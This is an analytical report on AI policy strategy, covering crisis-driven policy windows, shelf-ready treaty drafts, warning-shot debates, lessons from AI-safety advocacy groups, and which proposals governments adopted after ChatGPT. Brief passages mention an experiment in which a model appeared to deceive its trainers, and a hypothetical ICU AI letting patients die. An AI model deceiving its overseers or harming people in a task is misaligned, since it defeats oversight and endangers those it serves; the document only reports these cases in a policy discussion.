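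After the Midwest floods of 1993, specialists wanted money for mitigation before disasters. Congress instead raised the mitigation share of relief spending from 10% to 15%, so communities still got the money only after a disaster. The specialists got an explicit pre-disaster programme in 2000, although Birkland thought its funds were too small to do much about moderate or large disasters. Other responses have also been slow, such as the earthquake programme of 1977, which was partly a response to earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and California in 1971.

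Such programmes weren't safe after adoption either. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started Project Impact, which helped towns and businesses prepare together. Supporters credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle from an earthquake in February 2001, but the Bush administration ended it that year, and members of Congress failed to restore its $25 million. Birkland suggests that it was easy to end because it was the former FEMA director's initiative, not a requirement of Congress, and because few local champions fought for it. After September 11, terrorism pushed the subject further down the agenda, so a crisis can also set back a prepared reform.

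This evidence favours some campaigning before the disaster. Organised supporters can keep asking for prevention after attention has moved to rebuilding, and can defend a programme when its first champion leaves. A mass movement isn't always necessary, since the earthquake specialists got their programme without one.

### Preparing a treaty for an AI crisis

The most detailed attempt to apply this history to AI comes from Chatham House, a think tank in London. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules are close to impossible while the United States and China compete for the lead. They think a serious AI crisis might change that, so they recommend that governments prepare draft agreements now. They call this approach "explicitly second-best" because they would prefer countries to agree without a disaster.

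They set three conditions for an off-the-shelf agreement. First, states must agree on its core in advance: its scope, main obligations, wording and means of implementation, and, in general terms, how to handle compliance. Second, the rest must be modular, so that negotiators can adapt it to the crisis that occurs. Third, the organisations that will carry it out must be ready to use existing enforcement mechanisms, alone or alongside new ones.

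The first condition is the hardest to reconcile with Wilkinson and colleagues' own diagnosis that the leading powers can't agree on binding rules today. If they're right, it isn't obvious why those powers would agree on the main obligations of a treaty they might need later. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that governments can talk more freely when they don't have to sign, pay for or enforce anything yet, and can leave the most contentious questions until the treaty takes effect. That seems plausible for an emergency hotline or a duty to report accidents, but less so for limits on training, where even a draft could reveal what a government is prepared to give up.

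Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016 to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendment phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), chemicals used in fridges and air conditioners. They say that an American-led draft was ready years before the politics allowed it, which led to a faster agreement on protecting the ozone layer. But the main reason for phasing down HFCs was that they warm the climate. Industry had adopted them because they don't destroy ozone the way older chemicals did.

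The example also involved no crisis. The United States, Canada and Mexico proposed a phase-down year after year, and countries discussed it informally until enough of them agreed. They could also use a treaty that already had members, regular meetings and a fund to help poorer countries comply. This suggests that drafting early is useful, but the process looks much more like Kingdon's "softening up" than like a plan kept ready for a disaster.

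Wilkinson and colleagues drew their broader lessons from expert interviews and three case studies: the financial crisis, COVID-19 and WannaCry. WannaCry was a malicious program that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. They concluded that a crisis is more likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, people already trust the experts in the field, and an institution already coordinates the field. The financial crisis met these conditions fairly well. WannaCry led to reforms in Britain but few international rules, because no institution had the authority or a procedure ready.

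Three cases can't establish a general rule, but the last condition fits the American record. Two existing institutions, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, ran the 2008 rescue, and the cyber reporting law gave its work to an existing agency. For AI, the report recommends giving safety institutes formal duties in a crisis and matching funding. A shelf-ready proposal could then be something more modest than a new licensing regime, such as emergency powers for a body that already tests models.

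### Elmore's objection

All this assumes that people will recognise an AI disaster as one. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks they often won't. Many people worried about AI hope for a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that alerts everyone to the danger before a much larger one. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) calls that hope callous and mistaken about how people change their minds.

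Elmore argues that a warning shot works only if people already know that the evidence it supplies would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action, can recognise it quickly, and can see an appropriate next step from it. Most of the work therefore happens before the event. She uses herself as an example. She had thought for years about what it would mean if a machine learned to use language, so when she saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, she quit her job and started PauseAI US within months.

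She contrasts this with an imagined accident in which an AI system that runs intensive care machines decides to let thousands of patients die. Journalists first report deaths at separate hospitals and blame a power cut or a faulty update. Rumours of murder follow. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people have started arguing about end-of-life care instead. The next event like this shocks people less because they have heard of something similar.

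The scenario is invented, but Elmore also points to real events that she thinks people wasted. Researchers had long said that catching a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop. When an experiment at the AI company Anthropic produced something like that, experts argued about whether it was what they had meant. Elmore asks how the public is supposed to rally around a warning if specialists can't agree on what counts as one.

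*Warning shots for AI existential risk* reaches a similar conclusion using eight criteria, two of which are especially hard for an AI incident to meet. People have to blame the event on AI, which would be difficult if somebody used a model to design a virus, since scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. They also have to respond by wanting less AI development, but the essay expects governments to buy more AI for defence after a cyberattack. Even if a group had a well-drafted bill to restrict frontier models ready, the crisis could create an opportunity for a different policy instead.

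One reader of Elmore's post accepted most of her argument but argued that a different kind of preparation still helps when a policy window opens. If change comes in bursts, it makes sense to keep policy binders and communication plans ready, protect credibility, and build relationships instead of constantly pushing for a law. The reader added that some warnings that sound excessive today might seem reasonable at such a moment. Elmore agreed with all of these suggestions and saw no conflict with her argument, which was that some part of the movement also has to do the slow persuading, because nobody can turn up after a disaster and expect people to accept their explanation of it.

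That leaves less disagreement than the title of her post suggests. The bank rescue is a partial exception to Elmore's rule. Most Americans had never heard of the credit markets that were failing, and the Treasury got its law by concentrating on the 535 members of Congress, while hardly defending the plan in public. But a Treasury secretary and a Fed chairman could explain the danger, and members saw share prices fall within hours of voting no. After an AI accident, there may be no comparable officials to explain the danger and no immediate market reaction.

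### The plans nobody remembers

gabsherm starts each example with a famous law and looks back for the document behind it. Washington produces so many proposals that there will nearly always be one. To learn how often prepared proposals are adopted, one would have to start with those available in September 2001 or September 2008 and count how many became law. The Treasury's regulatory blueprint would be on the 2008 list, but most of those documents are now obscure, as are the groups that wrote them.

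All three of the famously successful laws also came through relationships inside government, as gabsherm points out. None of them is an example of an independent advocacy group giving Congress a bill during a crisis and seeing it pass. That may have happened elsewhere, but the successes of the Treasury and the Justice Department are a poor guide to a small AI group's chances. Such a group's draft has a much better chance if someone in office has already adopted it as their own.

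## What does campaigning teach, and when is the lesson worth its cost?

Persuading somebody in office to adopt a draft takes political skill, and most people who worry about advanced AI have little of it. *An Activist View of AI Governance* (Green-Lowe, 2025), a series of essays by the former head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), argues that they will learn it only by campaigning. The people who best understand the risks tend to be computer scientists and philosophers. Few of them have stood for election, and those who have worked in government mostly did technical jobs. Green-Lowe doesn't think they can learn political skill by writing white papers, any more than a trainee paediatrician could learn her job by publishing in medical journals.

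He uses "practice" to mean taking an idea to politicians, volunteers and journalists, and seeing whether the volunteers turn up and the journalists print any of it. It also means getting to know people. A respected paper may earn its author an introduction to a senator's office, but someone still has to use the introduction and keep in touch often enough that the office remembers them. He thinks most researchers have neither the time nor the wish to do this.

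Green-Lowe suggests that groups that don't feel ready for a fight begin with a less controversial policy, or in a state legislature, where there is less competition. If they insist on doing research, he says they should research politicians. They could find out who is chief of staff to an influential senator, what that person has said about AI, and who went to the same university and could arrange a coffee. A group that wants whistleblower protections should know that Senator Chuck Grassley strongly supports whistleblowers. Green-Lowe warns against doing too much research even of this kind, since no political situation exactly repeats an earlier one.

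Advocates from places like Berkeley can easily make AI safety sound like a left-wing cause, but he concedes that about four hours of training per person solves the problem. This weakens his case a little, because if he's right, advocates don't need to learn the lesson by annoying Republicans. The argument for practice depends on whether campaigning teaches important lessons that a short course or a few phone calls can't.

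Three advocacy efforts are documented in enough detail to look for lessons from campaigning. All the accounts come mainly from the advocates themselves, and Green-Lowe wrote his history of CAIP as an appeal for donations. None of the accounts compares the campaign's results with those of a similar group that drafted proposals without campaigning.

### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. Much of that team left soon after the first professionals arrived in the winter, and CAIP didn't reach its full strength of ten until January 2025. By May 2025, according to Green-Lowe, it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and appeared in 46 news stories.

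The clearest lesson about the bill itself was where to put the new regulator. Congressional staff kept asking which Cabinet department would run it, so CAIP studied the organisation charts of the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. One candidate was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards within Commerce. But NIST isn't a regulator, and CAIP learned from NIST employees that the agency didn't want to house an office that would enforce AI safety rules. CAIP concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office. Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same solution in December 2024, though Green-Lowe doesn't claim that Romney got it from CAIP.

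Green-Lowe says that nobody would learn this from a literature review, because academics rarely write about what NIST wants. That's true of NIST's preferences, but its legal role is public knowledge. CAIP learned the preferences by talking to NIST, which a researcher could have done without asking Congress for anything. The meetings on Capitol Hill did teach CAIP how much staff cared about the question.

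The 2025 bill relied more on private audits in an attempt to attract Republican support. Republicans had won the White House and both chambers of Congress the previous November, so anyone who followed the news could have seen that the bill would need their support.

The meetings had more effect on the pitch. When CAIP's staff talked about banning or pausing research on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, they got blank stares and the meeting soon ended. When they talked about compulsory security audits, offices invited them back to see more senior people. The offices also asked what other groups thought of the bill and which part of the public CAIP represented. CAIP lost credibility when it had no good answer, and it later built a network of student groups at 25 colleges.

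A congressional office asks such questions when somebody wants the member's name on a bill, and has little reason to ask them of a researcher who only wants information. Still, an experienced lobbyist could have warned CAIP about these questions, and its lobbying team eventually included three people who had each spent at least ten years on Capitol Hill.

The results were modest. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their own AI bills, such as one to keep safety officials financially independent, but none of those bills passed. CAIP was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million for ways for laboratories to check who is buying synthetic DNA. Several offices asked CAIP to suggest additions to the annual defence and spending bills, and it sent fifteen. That was a sensible use of its time, because the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had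 achieved a lot in the same way.

The model bill was unlikely to pass, but Green-Lowe wanted to ask Congress for it anyway so that the plan would seem familiar and serious when members needed one. He thought a mass movement strong enough to steer Congress was many years away and a crisis was more likely to create an opening. Committee lawyers and legislative directors were already asking CAIP for advice, which he took as good evidence that they would ask again after a disaster.

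CAIP shut down before it could find out. It needed at least $1.6 million a year, mostly for salaries and health insurance. In 2024 several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 one funder after another turned it down without specific criticism, and some said that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. CAIP had also made mistakes, such as hiring too fast and putting people in jobs that didn't suit them. By May it had about $150,000 left, and Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported soon afterwards that CAIP had shut down for lack of funding.

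CAIP averaged about six staff over nearly two years. At its 2025 cost of $160,000 a person per year, that comes to a little under $2 million, or about $4,500 for each congressional meeting. This estimate is crude and probably too high, because the first volunteers cost much less and the staff also wrote papers and newsletters. But asking NIST whether it wanted to be a regulator would have cost almost nothing. The relationships were the expensive part, and Green-Lowe warned that closing would damage them. When political alarm about AI surged in 2026, CAIP's former staff may still have known the right people, but they no longer had an organisation or a bill to lobby for.

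### Akash Wasil's two months in Washington

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil, who worked on policy at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. He describes them under the pen name Orpheus in the online dialogue *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Orpheus and hath, 2023). He had little policy experience beyond student politics. Before the meetings, he consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance. The vast majority had never talked to congressional staff, and one fairly prominent person told him not to do it.

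He was helping to write a reply to a federal agency that had asked for comments on AI accountability, and he wanted to try out its ideas, which included a licensing system. He doesn't report changing the licensing plan as a result. Staff most wanted a draft bill, which he didn't have. If he did it again, he would bring one, make the 20-plus-page reply much shorter, and carry a one-page summary and business cards from the start, all of which a former staffer could have told him to do.

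Wasil also learned things that would have been hard to learn without going. About one office in ten was considering introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in somebody else's. Only about four of the staff he met both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill along. He found no region, party or other trait that predicted who they would be. Wasil thinks most of the trip's impact came from finding these people and getting to know them. A list of such people is valuable to anyone trying to pass a bill, though it goes out of date as staff change jobs.

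In his pitch, he listed the danger of losing control of AI among other threats and rarely made it his main point. Staff were less sceptical than he had feared, and he later thought he should have stressed it more. He couldn't be sure how well he had done, because being kind to visitors is part of a staffer's job, so he looked at whether they introduced him to colleagues or sent him their drafts, and only a minority did.

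The trip took one person two months, and he wasn't pressing anyone to pass a particular bill, so it was closer to a large set of interviews than a campaign. For a small group, a trip like this is a much cheaper way to find allies than running an office in Washington for two years.

### ControlAI in Britain and Canada

ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has a longer record. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, counts 140 introductory briefings in the United Kingdom between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 126 were with parliamentarians and the rest only with their staff.

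ControlAI asked the lawmakers it briefed to support a public statement. The statement says that leading scientists and AI company heads want the world to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. About one in three of the lawmakers at the first 70 or so briefings agreed to support it, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). By February 2026, more than 100 lawmakers had agreed.

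The first ten supporters were the hardest to recruit, because nobody wanted to go first. The next 30 or 40 came steadily as the briefings continued. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and each new name took less work. A longer list of names would have helped even if the pitch had never improved, so this doesn't necessarily mean the team was getting better at its job. García Martínez also points out that AI had become more visible in everyday life and that sexualised deepfakes had become a political issue.

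Mass emails contributed much less. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails and that these directly produced about 5 to 10 supporters, with at least 1,000 emails sent for each supporter gained.

A good salesperson would know many of the lessons about the pitch. García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause human extinction, since an unknown campaigner then has to prove it. She shows lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction risk and lets them read the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it. After a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what practical steps to take, she began mentioning such steps earlier in the conversation. She suggests keeping about 80% of a pitch the same and using the rest to experiment.

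ControlAI's policy changed too, and unusually, it became stronger. The group first asked for binding regulation and later argued for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to García Martínez, this was because lawmakers had come to understand the problem better and ControlAI could discuss a stronger remedy with them, not because they had found a flaw in the original request. Out-Law News, a legal news service, has since reported on British lawmakers seeking a ban. CAIP had moved in the opposite direction, revising its bill to suit a more sceptical Congress.

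One episode strongly supports Green-Lowe's view. When ControlAI first showed its statement to several MPs and staffers, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". A careful researcher would have interviewed these same people, but they were wrong, and ControlAI found this out only by asking for signatures.

García Martínez concludes that advocates shouldn't give up a central message because a few people dislike it. This advice is risky because a group that ignored similar warnings and failed would be less likely to publish an essay about it. CAIP, by contrast, stopped talking about a ban after getting blank stares. Both groups may have been right, because a British MP risks much less by signing a statement than a member of Congress does by sponsoring a bill.

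The Canadian campaign suggests that advocates can pass on some of what they learn. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, reports that Samuel Buteau, working alone for ControlAI, followed the group's playbook in the Canadian Parliament and brought together MPs from several parties who signed its statement. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) says the group's work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, at which Buteau testified. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices.

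If one person could repeat in a new country what a team had worked out by trial and error, a good manual can replace some practice. Buteau also had the advantage that dozens of British lawmakers had already signed, which a manual can't provide.

García Martínez compares briefing lawmakers to tennis, in which she still misses half her serves despite having read Andre Agassi's memoir and queued for Wimbledon. Mistakes are harder to notice in a briefing than in tennis, because a lawmaker who thinks the briefing was foolish will usually thank the visitor and say nothing. Like Wasil, she therefore judges meetings by what people do next. An advocate who asks for a signature learns something from a refusal that a researcher who asks only for opinions might miss.

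Researchers can get some of this experience without campaigning for a bill. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes how an Oxford team spent months preparing five-minute briefings for British parliamentarians on access to frontier AI, but few of the conversations followed the script.

### The dispute over staffing

If practice teaches so much, the field may have too few people practising. In 2025, Green-Lowe tried to count the researchers and advocates at organisations working on AI governance in the United States, sorting people by the job titles on the organisations' websites and, to some extent, LinkedIn. He counted policy analysts as researchers and communications directors as advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He arrived at 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers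 for every advocate.

He then allowed for researchers who also do some advocacy. If they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates, the ratio falls to a little under three.

These figures depend on several judgement calls. He left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Counting them all as researchers would raise the ratio to about 4. He also left out CAIP's own ten staff, because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates would lower it to about 3.1. He excluded technical safety researchers, government employees and people based in Britain, which has many governance researchers. He kept the list of names private, so outsiders can't easily check how he classified people. Segerie uses the same count, so his essay isn't independent evidence for it.

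Green-Lowe thinks the ratio is backwards because research mostly changes policy by making advocates more effective. He compares the field to a building site. With a thousand workers, it makes sense for one to survey the land full-time because the survey helps everyone else, but with only two, both should be putting up walls. There are fewer than 60 advocates, so even an excellent paper has few people to take it to Congress. He also lists several policy ideas that nobody has turned into a usable text.

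Segerie would like to see one advocate for every researcher, or perhaps three, partly because people seldom change their minds after hearing something once. He cites David Broockman and Joshua Kalla's study of doorstep canvassing, in which ten-minute conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He infers that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser achieves almost nothing, and that several groups need to repeat the same message. The study concerned voters, who may respond differently from officials. If he is right, though, a campaign that runs out of money after a year wastes much of what it has spent. Segerie admits he has an interest in the answer, since his think tank does this kind of work.

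The case for putting research first starts with the risk of passing a bad law. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and talent in AI governance, warns that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval rules could burden researchers and favour the largest companies without making AI safe. It calls for technical research aimed at existing regulatory proposals, and for closer collaboration between researchers and policymakers. CAIP's permit system is one of the kinds of rule covered by this warning. On this view, Green-Lowe's building site analogy leaves out an important use of research, because an agency that has to test models needs reliable tests whether or not advocates have read about them.

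Funders also have reason to be cautious because a clumsy campaign might turn AI safety into a partisan issue or leave a country with the wrong rules, while unsuccessful research usually wastes only money. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy saw no consensus even on whether speeding up AI development would be good, and by 2023 he supported some policies only tentatively.

Green-Lowe replies that the field has moved past this stage. He thinks a company about to release a billion-dollar model should at least have to get a second opinion from an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, and that almost any such rule would be better than none.

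Segerie traces much of the disagreement to how likely people think a catastrophe is. The policy writer Dean Ball thinks it unlikely and worries more about governments locking in bad rules, while someone who thinks an AI takeover is about as likely as not will worry more about delay. Segerie accepts that groups known for advocacy can lose their place in technical and diplomatic meetings, and he suggests that some organisations work inside them while others campaign outside.

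Neither he nor Green-Lowe shows what one more advocate would achieve compared with one more researcher. A funder needs to know this and can't learn it from a count of existing staff. García Martínez agrees that the field needs far more advocacy but doesn't put much weight on the ratio either.

### A small model with invented numbers

A short calculation can show which assumptions matter most. All the probabilities in it are invented. Suppose that a group has a draft on the shelf when a policy window opens, and that the draft passes with chance q. If the group has campaigned beforehand, its lessons and contacts add d to that chance. But with chance b the campaign provokes opposition that wouldn't otherwise have existed, and this cuts the total by a fraction k. On average, the campaigner's bill passes with chance

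(q + d)(1 − bk)

and campaigning is the better choice if this is more than q.

Suppose q is 0.10, d is 0.05 and b is 0.5. If opposition cuts the chance by 40% (k = 0.4), campaigning gives a chance of 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, which is better than the 0.10 from keeping the proposal on the shelf. If opposition cuts it by 80% (k = 0.8), campaigning gives 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, which is worse than not campaigning.

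Rearranging the formula shows that campaigning is the better choice whenever bk is less than d/(q + d), which is one third here. A group with worse prospects can provoke more opposition and still gain from campaigning. The limit is about 0.71 if q is only 0.02, and about 0.14 if q is 0.30. Unknown outsiders therefore have little to lose by campaigning, but well-connected insiders may do better to keep quiet, as the Treasury did with its bank rescue plan in the spring of 2008.

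If Green-Lowe is right that delay doesn't avoid opposition, the same cut would apply to the shelf draft, and the campaigner would always do better. The result therefore depends heavily on whether waiting avoids any opposition.

Drafts also go out of date, especially in AI, where a sensible compute threshold can soon become useless. If a draft loses 30% of its value each year, about a third remains after three years (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), and the shelved draft's chance falls from 0.10 to about 0.034. A campaigner who keeps the bill up to date, and whose contacts stay in place, still has a 0.09 chance even with the stronger opposition. But this is a poor argument for campaigning if somebody could update the shelved draft in a few weeks each year. The lessons of a campaign also lose value, because friendly staff leave and Congress changes hands. If everything loses 30% of its value a year,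 both options shrink by the same proportion and the better choice stays the same.

Even a small chance of an early win can justify a campaign that would otherwise be a mistake. Suppose the opposition is strong, but there is a 3% chance of passing the bill before any window opens. The campaigner's total rises from 0.09 to about 0.117, which is higher than the total for keeping the proposal on the shelf until a window opens. Any chance above about 1.1% would be enough. More than 150 AI bills failed in 2023 and 2024, but the chance for each bill could still be as high as about 2%, so an early win in Washington is unlikely but can't be ignored. If the early win is a weak law that is worth only half as much as the full bill and uses up the later opportunity, its chance has to be at least 2.4% for campaigning to be the better choice.

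Campaigning hurts a group's chances if the window opens after the campaign has stirred up opponents but before the group has learned anything useful. In that case d is zero, and even with the milder opposition, the campaigner's chance is 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the shelf. With these numbers, campaigning makes sense only if the group is more likely than not to learn its lessons before the window opens. CAIP took ten months to publish its first bill and nineteen to assemble its full team. A group that shuts down before the window opens has much the same problem, because its opponents are still there and its knowledge has scattered.

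The test is harder to pass once money is counted. Two years at CAIP's final budget would cost $3.2 million. In the favourable case, campaigning raises the chance of success by two percentage points, so each point costs about $1.6 million, or less after subtracting what the group would have spent on drafting alone. That could be cheap for a law that prevents a catastrophe, but a funder would want to compare it with other ways of getting the same two points.

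Quiet consultation is one of those ways. If interviews with officials, former staffers and experienced lobbyists supply half of the lessons without provoking anybody, the shelf draft's chance rises to 0.125, slightly better than the campaigner's 0.12. Half may be too low for lessons about the text, since CAIP could have settled the NIST question with a few conversations, but too high for lessons about people, since ControlAI got the wrong answer from its interviews about who would sign. A group of ten could therefore work out most of its bill in private meetings and start campaigning when its main question is who will support the bill in public.

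## Which prepared proposals were used when ChatGPT opened a window?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by the following spring officials in Washington, London and Brussels wanted to know what they could do about AI. That April, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a post listing some of the proposals then available, because many people had been asking him for ideas. None of the twelve was his own. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail for immediate use, though experts had begun to draft most of them.

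Strictly speaking, none of the proposals on his list were shelf-ready. Governments still adopted about half of them in some form by the end of 2025, because officials, think-tank staff and companies supplied the missing detail after the window opened. In the United States, the proposals that got furthest were mostly ones that officials could adopt without a major new law.

### Reporting large training runs

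The best-documented case involves Jason Matheny, who left the White House in 2022 and became president of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), he advised a Senate committee in March 2023 to "consider requirements for tracking" where AI hardware goes and what people use it for, but this advice was too vague for an official to act on.

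Six weeks later, Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told another Senate panel that the government could use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. The 1950 law gives the president powers over industry for national defence. He suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips for clusters, 10²⁷ bit operations for training runs and 100 billion parameters for models. In June, Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, gave the threshold for training runs as 10²⁶ operations.

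President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 relied on the same act and used the same figure. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing powerful general models. The companies had to describe their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their models' safety test results. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a very large computer cluster had to report its location and computing power.

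RAND helped write the order, though accounts differ on how much. Senator Ted Cruz, who opposed the order, demanded an explanation in a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The letter cites a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in the section containing the reporting rules. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

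Cruz also exaggerated in claiming that the order contained all six recommendations Jeff Alstott of RAND had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) wanted independent assessors to review frontier models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and suggested holding back unsafe models until developers had fixed them. But the order only required companies to report the results of their own tests.

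Even this unusually good record doesn't prove that RAND caused the reporting rule. Alstott testified about six weeks before Biden signed the order. RAND may already have been helping with the draft by then, so the testimony could reflect what officials had said they wanted. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the White House, and the figure of 10²⁶ could have come from them, their former colleagues, or someone both sides had consulted. Other people also influenced the order. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* describes Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of AI strategy, inviting outside experts to the White House that spring. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) reports that the former president had a part in it.

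A match between a proposal and a later rule shows that the idea was around at the time. A researcher would need officials' drafts or emails to show that they took it from one particular document, and even those wouldn't show what the White House would have done without RAND's involvement.

The rule placed little burden on companies at first. ChinaTalk's *AI Executive Order* estimated that training GPT-4, then the most powerful model on the market, had probably used about a fifth of the threshold amount of compute. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), no developer had officially reported a model above the threshold as of July 2024. *On the Executive Order*, a commentary on LessWrong, argued that a much lower threshold would have been a strategic error and very hard to persuade the administration to accept, because it would immediately have affected companies other than the major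 labs.

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the order showed that agencies can run this kind of reporting scheme, but that no regulator has an independent technical way to check the compute figures companies report.

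### Government testing bodies

The idea of a government body that tests AI systems is older than ChatGPT. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments continually measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Because they worried that a new measurement office might produce information no policymaker needed, they suggested starting with small pilots, such as a competition to find vulnerabilities in widely used vision systems, for departments that already had a question. They predicted that if governments did nothing, new products would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried, badly informed laws.

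Anthropic, which Jack Clark had co-founded, offered a smaller, costed version in April 2023. *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (Anthropic, 2023) called for more money for AI measurement at NIST, the American standards agency, and described the idea as "shovel ready". In the memo behind it, Anthropic (2023) asked for $15 million above the 2023 level and 22 additional staff. Better measurement would also burden Anthropic much less than a licence requirement would.

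Britain acted first. On June 13, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) called for a national AI laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel. Five days later, the UK government named Ian Hogarth to run its new AI team (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, 2023). On November 2, the team became the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth remained its chair (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*).

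The government had already announced the taskforce in April, with £100 million, so these dates alone are not enough to credit the former prime minister and his co-author. Sentinel was also far more ambitious than the institute, which got much less money and no power to compel anybody. The extract in *Tony Blair Institute AI Safety Work* gives DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a guide to Sentinel's cost, and suggests that companies might one day be legally required to hand over details of their models.

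The United States announced an AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, the same week Britain announced its own. Congress provided $10 million for it in 2024 while cutting NIST's overall budget by more than 10%, according to a coalition letter from the Federation of American Scientists (2024). More than 90 companies, universities and nonprofits signed a letter supporting NIST's request for $48 million, Americans for Responsible Innovation reported.

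In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the U.S. AI Safety Institute test their models before release. THE Journal's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) quotes Clark welcoming the arrangement. The agreement went well beyond what Whittlestone and Clark had asked for in 2021, when they said governments shouldn't seek information about a company's systems that an ordinary customer couldn't get.

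Both institutes survived a change of government. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, seven months after Labour took office. In June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security and the competitiveness of American companies. BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) describes a wider move away from the Biden administration's focus on oversight, but CAISI kept working with companies on voluntary tests.

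Leicht's *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) called the institutes the main success of the period, because they built expertise without provoking the opposition that binding rules did. He also feared that the executive order's troubles would end the American institute. The institute outlived the order, probably in part because companies could refuse its requests and had little reason to fight it.

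### Licensing

Sam Altman called for a licensing agency at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. Muehlhauser's list had proposed licences a month earlier, for developing frontier models and for assembling the large clusters that train them. He thought other rules, such as security requirements, would be hard to enforce without a licence.

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, took up the idea in a framework they published that September. It proposed an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models and could audit them. The framework was about a page long and didn't specify a compute threshold, a budget, or where in the government the body would sit.

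Congress never voted on the licensing proposal. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that would have barred developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, but it hadn't passed by the end of the year. By then the Center for AI Policy had published two detailed permit bills, so a shortage of drafts can't explain why licensing failed. Unlike the reporting rule or the institutes, licensing needed a majority in Congress to create a regulator that could stop a company from releasing its main product.

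Outside the United States, China came closest to licensing. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. These requirements apply to releasing a service rather than developing a model.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

When ChatGPT appeared, the European Union was already discussing the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, was among the groups that had objected to this gap well before ChatGPT. In December 2022, national governments agreed on a version that covered general-purpose systems but left most of the duties for later.

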